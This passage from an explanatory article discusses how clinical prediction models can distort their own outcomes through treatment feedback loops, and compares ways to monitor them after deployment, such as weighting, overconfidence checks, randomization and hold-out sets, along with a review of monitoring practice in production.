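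The distortion can also make a harmful model look accurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives an illustrative case in which a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure. Because the prediction is below 10%, doctors decide against using a machine that would oxygenate the patient's blood, and the patient dies. The death appears to confirm the prediction, and a model retrained on such cases would predict even lower survival for similar patients.

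*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model can harm a group of patients and still do well after deployment at separating high-risk from low-risk patients. It also shows that if a model's predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after deployment, using it has not changed outcomes. A stable error rate is therefore weak evidence that using a model improves outcomes.

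### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to monitor only the patients whom doctors did not treat. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) studies this for models such as a sepsis alert that leads doctors to give antibiotics sooner. Untreated patients tend to have low predicted risks, so their overall error rate is misleading. The paper therefore checks whether the relation between predicted and actual risk changes over time. For example, if about 30% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% used to develop the condition, about 30% of such patients should still develop it later.

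This works if the prediction and other recorded facts explain why doctors treated some patients and not others, or if unrecorded factors affect the choice but the resulting bias stays constant. Neither condition is easy to verify. The method also has little information about patients whom doctors almost always treat. In simulations where risk changed most among high-risk patients, the monitor took much longer to detect the change when doctors relied too heavily on the model.

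On hospital records, the method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for a fixed model that predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery. A continually retrained version remained well calibrated.

A second remedy is to assign some treatments at random. Suppose the hospital randomly chooses 20 of the 200 high-risk patients to go without the extra appointment, and ten of them are readmitted. The estimate is then 50%, which is the model's true accuracy for high-risk predictions. But with 20 patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%. Withholding the appointments also harms patients, because the appointments would have prevented about six of those ten readmissions.

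Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared several ways to monitor a readmission model in simulations. One approach weights each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received. If high-risk patients have a 10% chance of receiving no appointment, each one who receives none counts ten times. The hospital knows these probabilities if it assigns treatment at random; otherwise, it has to estimate them in a separate period before monitoring starts. As doctors trust the model more, fewer high-risk patients go untreated, so the estimate of the model's performance depends more on each one.

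Another approach uses a model that predicts each patient's risk with and without an appointment. The monitor compares the outcome with the prediction for the treatment the patient received, and warns if the predictions are overconfident for any group it checks. This requires neither randomly assigned treatment nor weights, but it assumes that the recorded data explain the doctors' choices. Small errors that existed from the start can also trigger a warning.

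In the simulations, the model's accuracy dropped after 500 patients, and each monitor had a 10% limit on false alarms over 4,000 patients. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest when the change affected everyone, because treatment had already made the model look worse, but it was among the slowest in some other cases. Among the methods that allowed for treatment, the check for overconfidence was consistently the most powerful. Random treatment sped up detection only in some cases. These results favour the overconfidence check for this hospital, provided the model starts out well calibrated.

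Hospitals can also keep a hold-out set of patients whose doctors never see the risk score. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* argues that updating a model safely requires recent data on patients treated without it. But if the score is useful, doctors have less information when treating patients in the hold-out set. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that hold-out sets are difficult to implement for models that predict readmission or death.

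Since these remedies are costly, a hospital may first want to know whether predictions affect outcomes at all. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes a way to test this by intervening on a fixed number of cases, and how to repeat the test if the effect may change.

A carmaker could hardly measure the effect of warnings by withholding them from some drivers. It could instead collect calibration data before turning the alert on, or replay situations in a simulator with and without the warning, as Guerin and colleagues did. A simulator shows both outcomes, but its results are only as accurate as its model of traffic and drivers' reactions.

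### Monitoring in practice

The November 2026 review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* covers 94 sources, 39 of them websites for monitoring tools. The sources most often discuss monitoring operating performance (such as response time and cost), changes in inputs or outputs, and safety. Only two discuss monitoring changes in the relation between inputs and correct answers.

Thresholds are among the most common techniques in the review. Teams apply them to error rates, response times and business results, and often set them with some help from software. But 15 sources report problems with thresholds or the quality of alerts, and practitioners still describe false and badly prioritized alarms. The review finds little guidance on how to choose a threshold for a particular application. It recommends testing thresholds on data from a later period and checking some cases that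 caused no alarm, because a team can't otherwise find the problems its alarms missed.

The sources describe detection much more thoroughly than what happens next. Software usually sends the alert, but people do most of the diagnosis. The main automatic responses are blocking or altering unacceptable output, especially from generative models, and retraining, especially for traditional models. Retraining is risky when people have acted on the model's predictions, because the new data may contain the distortions described above. The review notes that more work is needed on correct labels that disappear because of corrective action, and on monitoring under such interventions.

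Few of the sources show that monitoring works in live use. Of the 78 that present a method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report evaluations in production. Tests rarely measure whether monitoring improves people's decisions or business results.

According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and European authorities stress continued monitoring of clinical models but don't specify how to detect a decline in performance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a study which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI-based healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.
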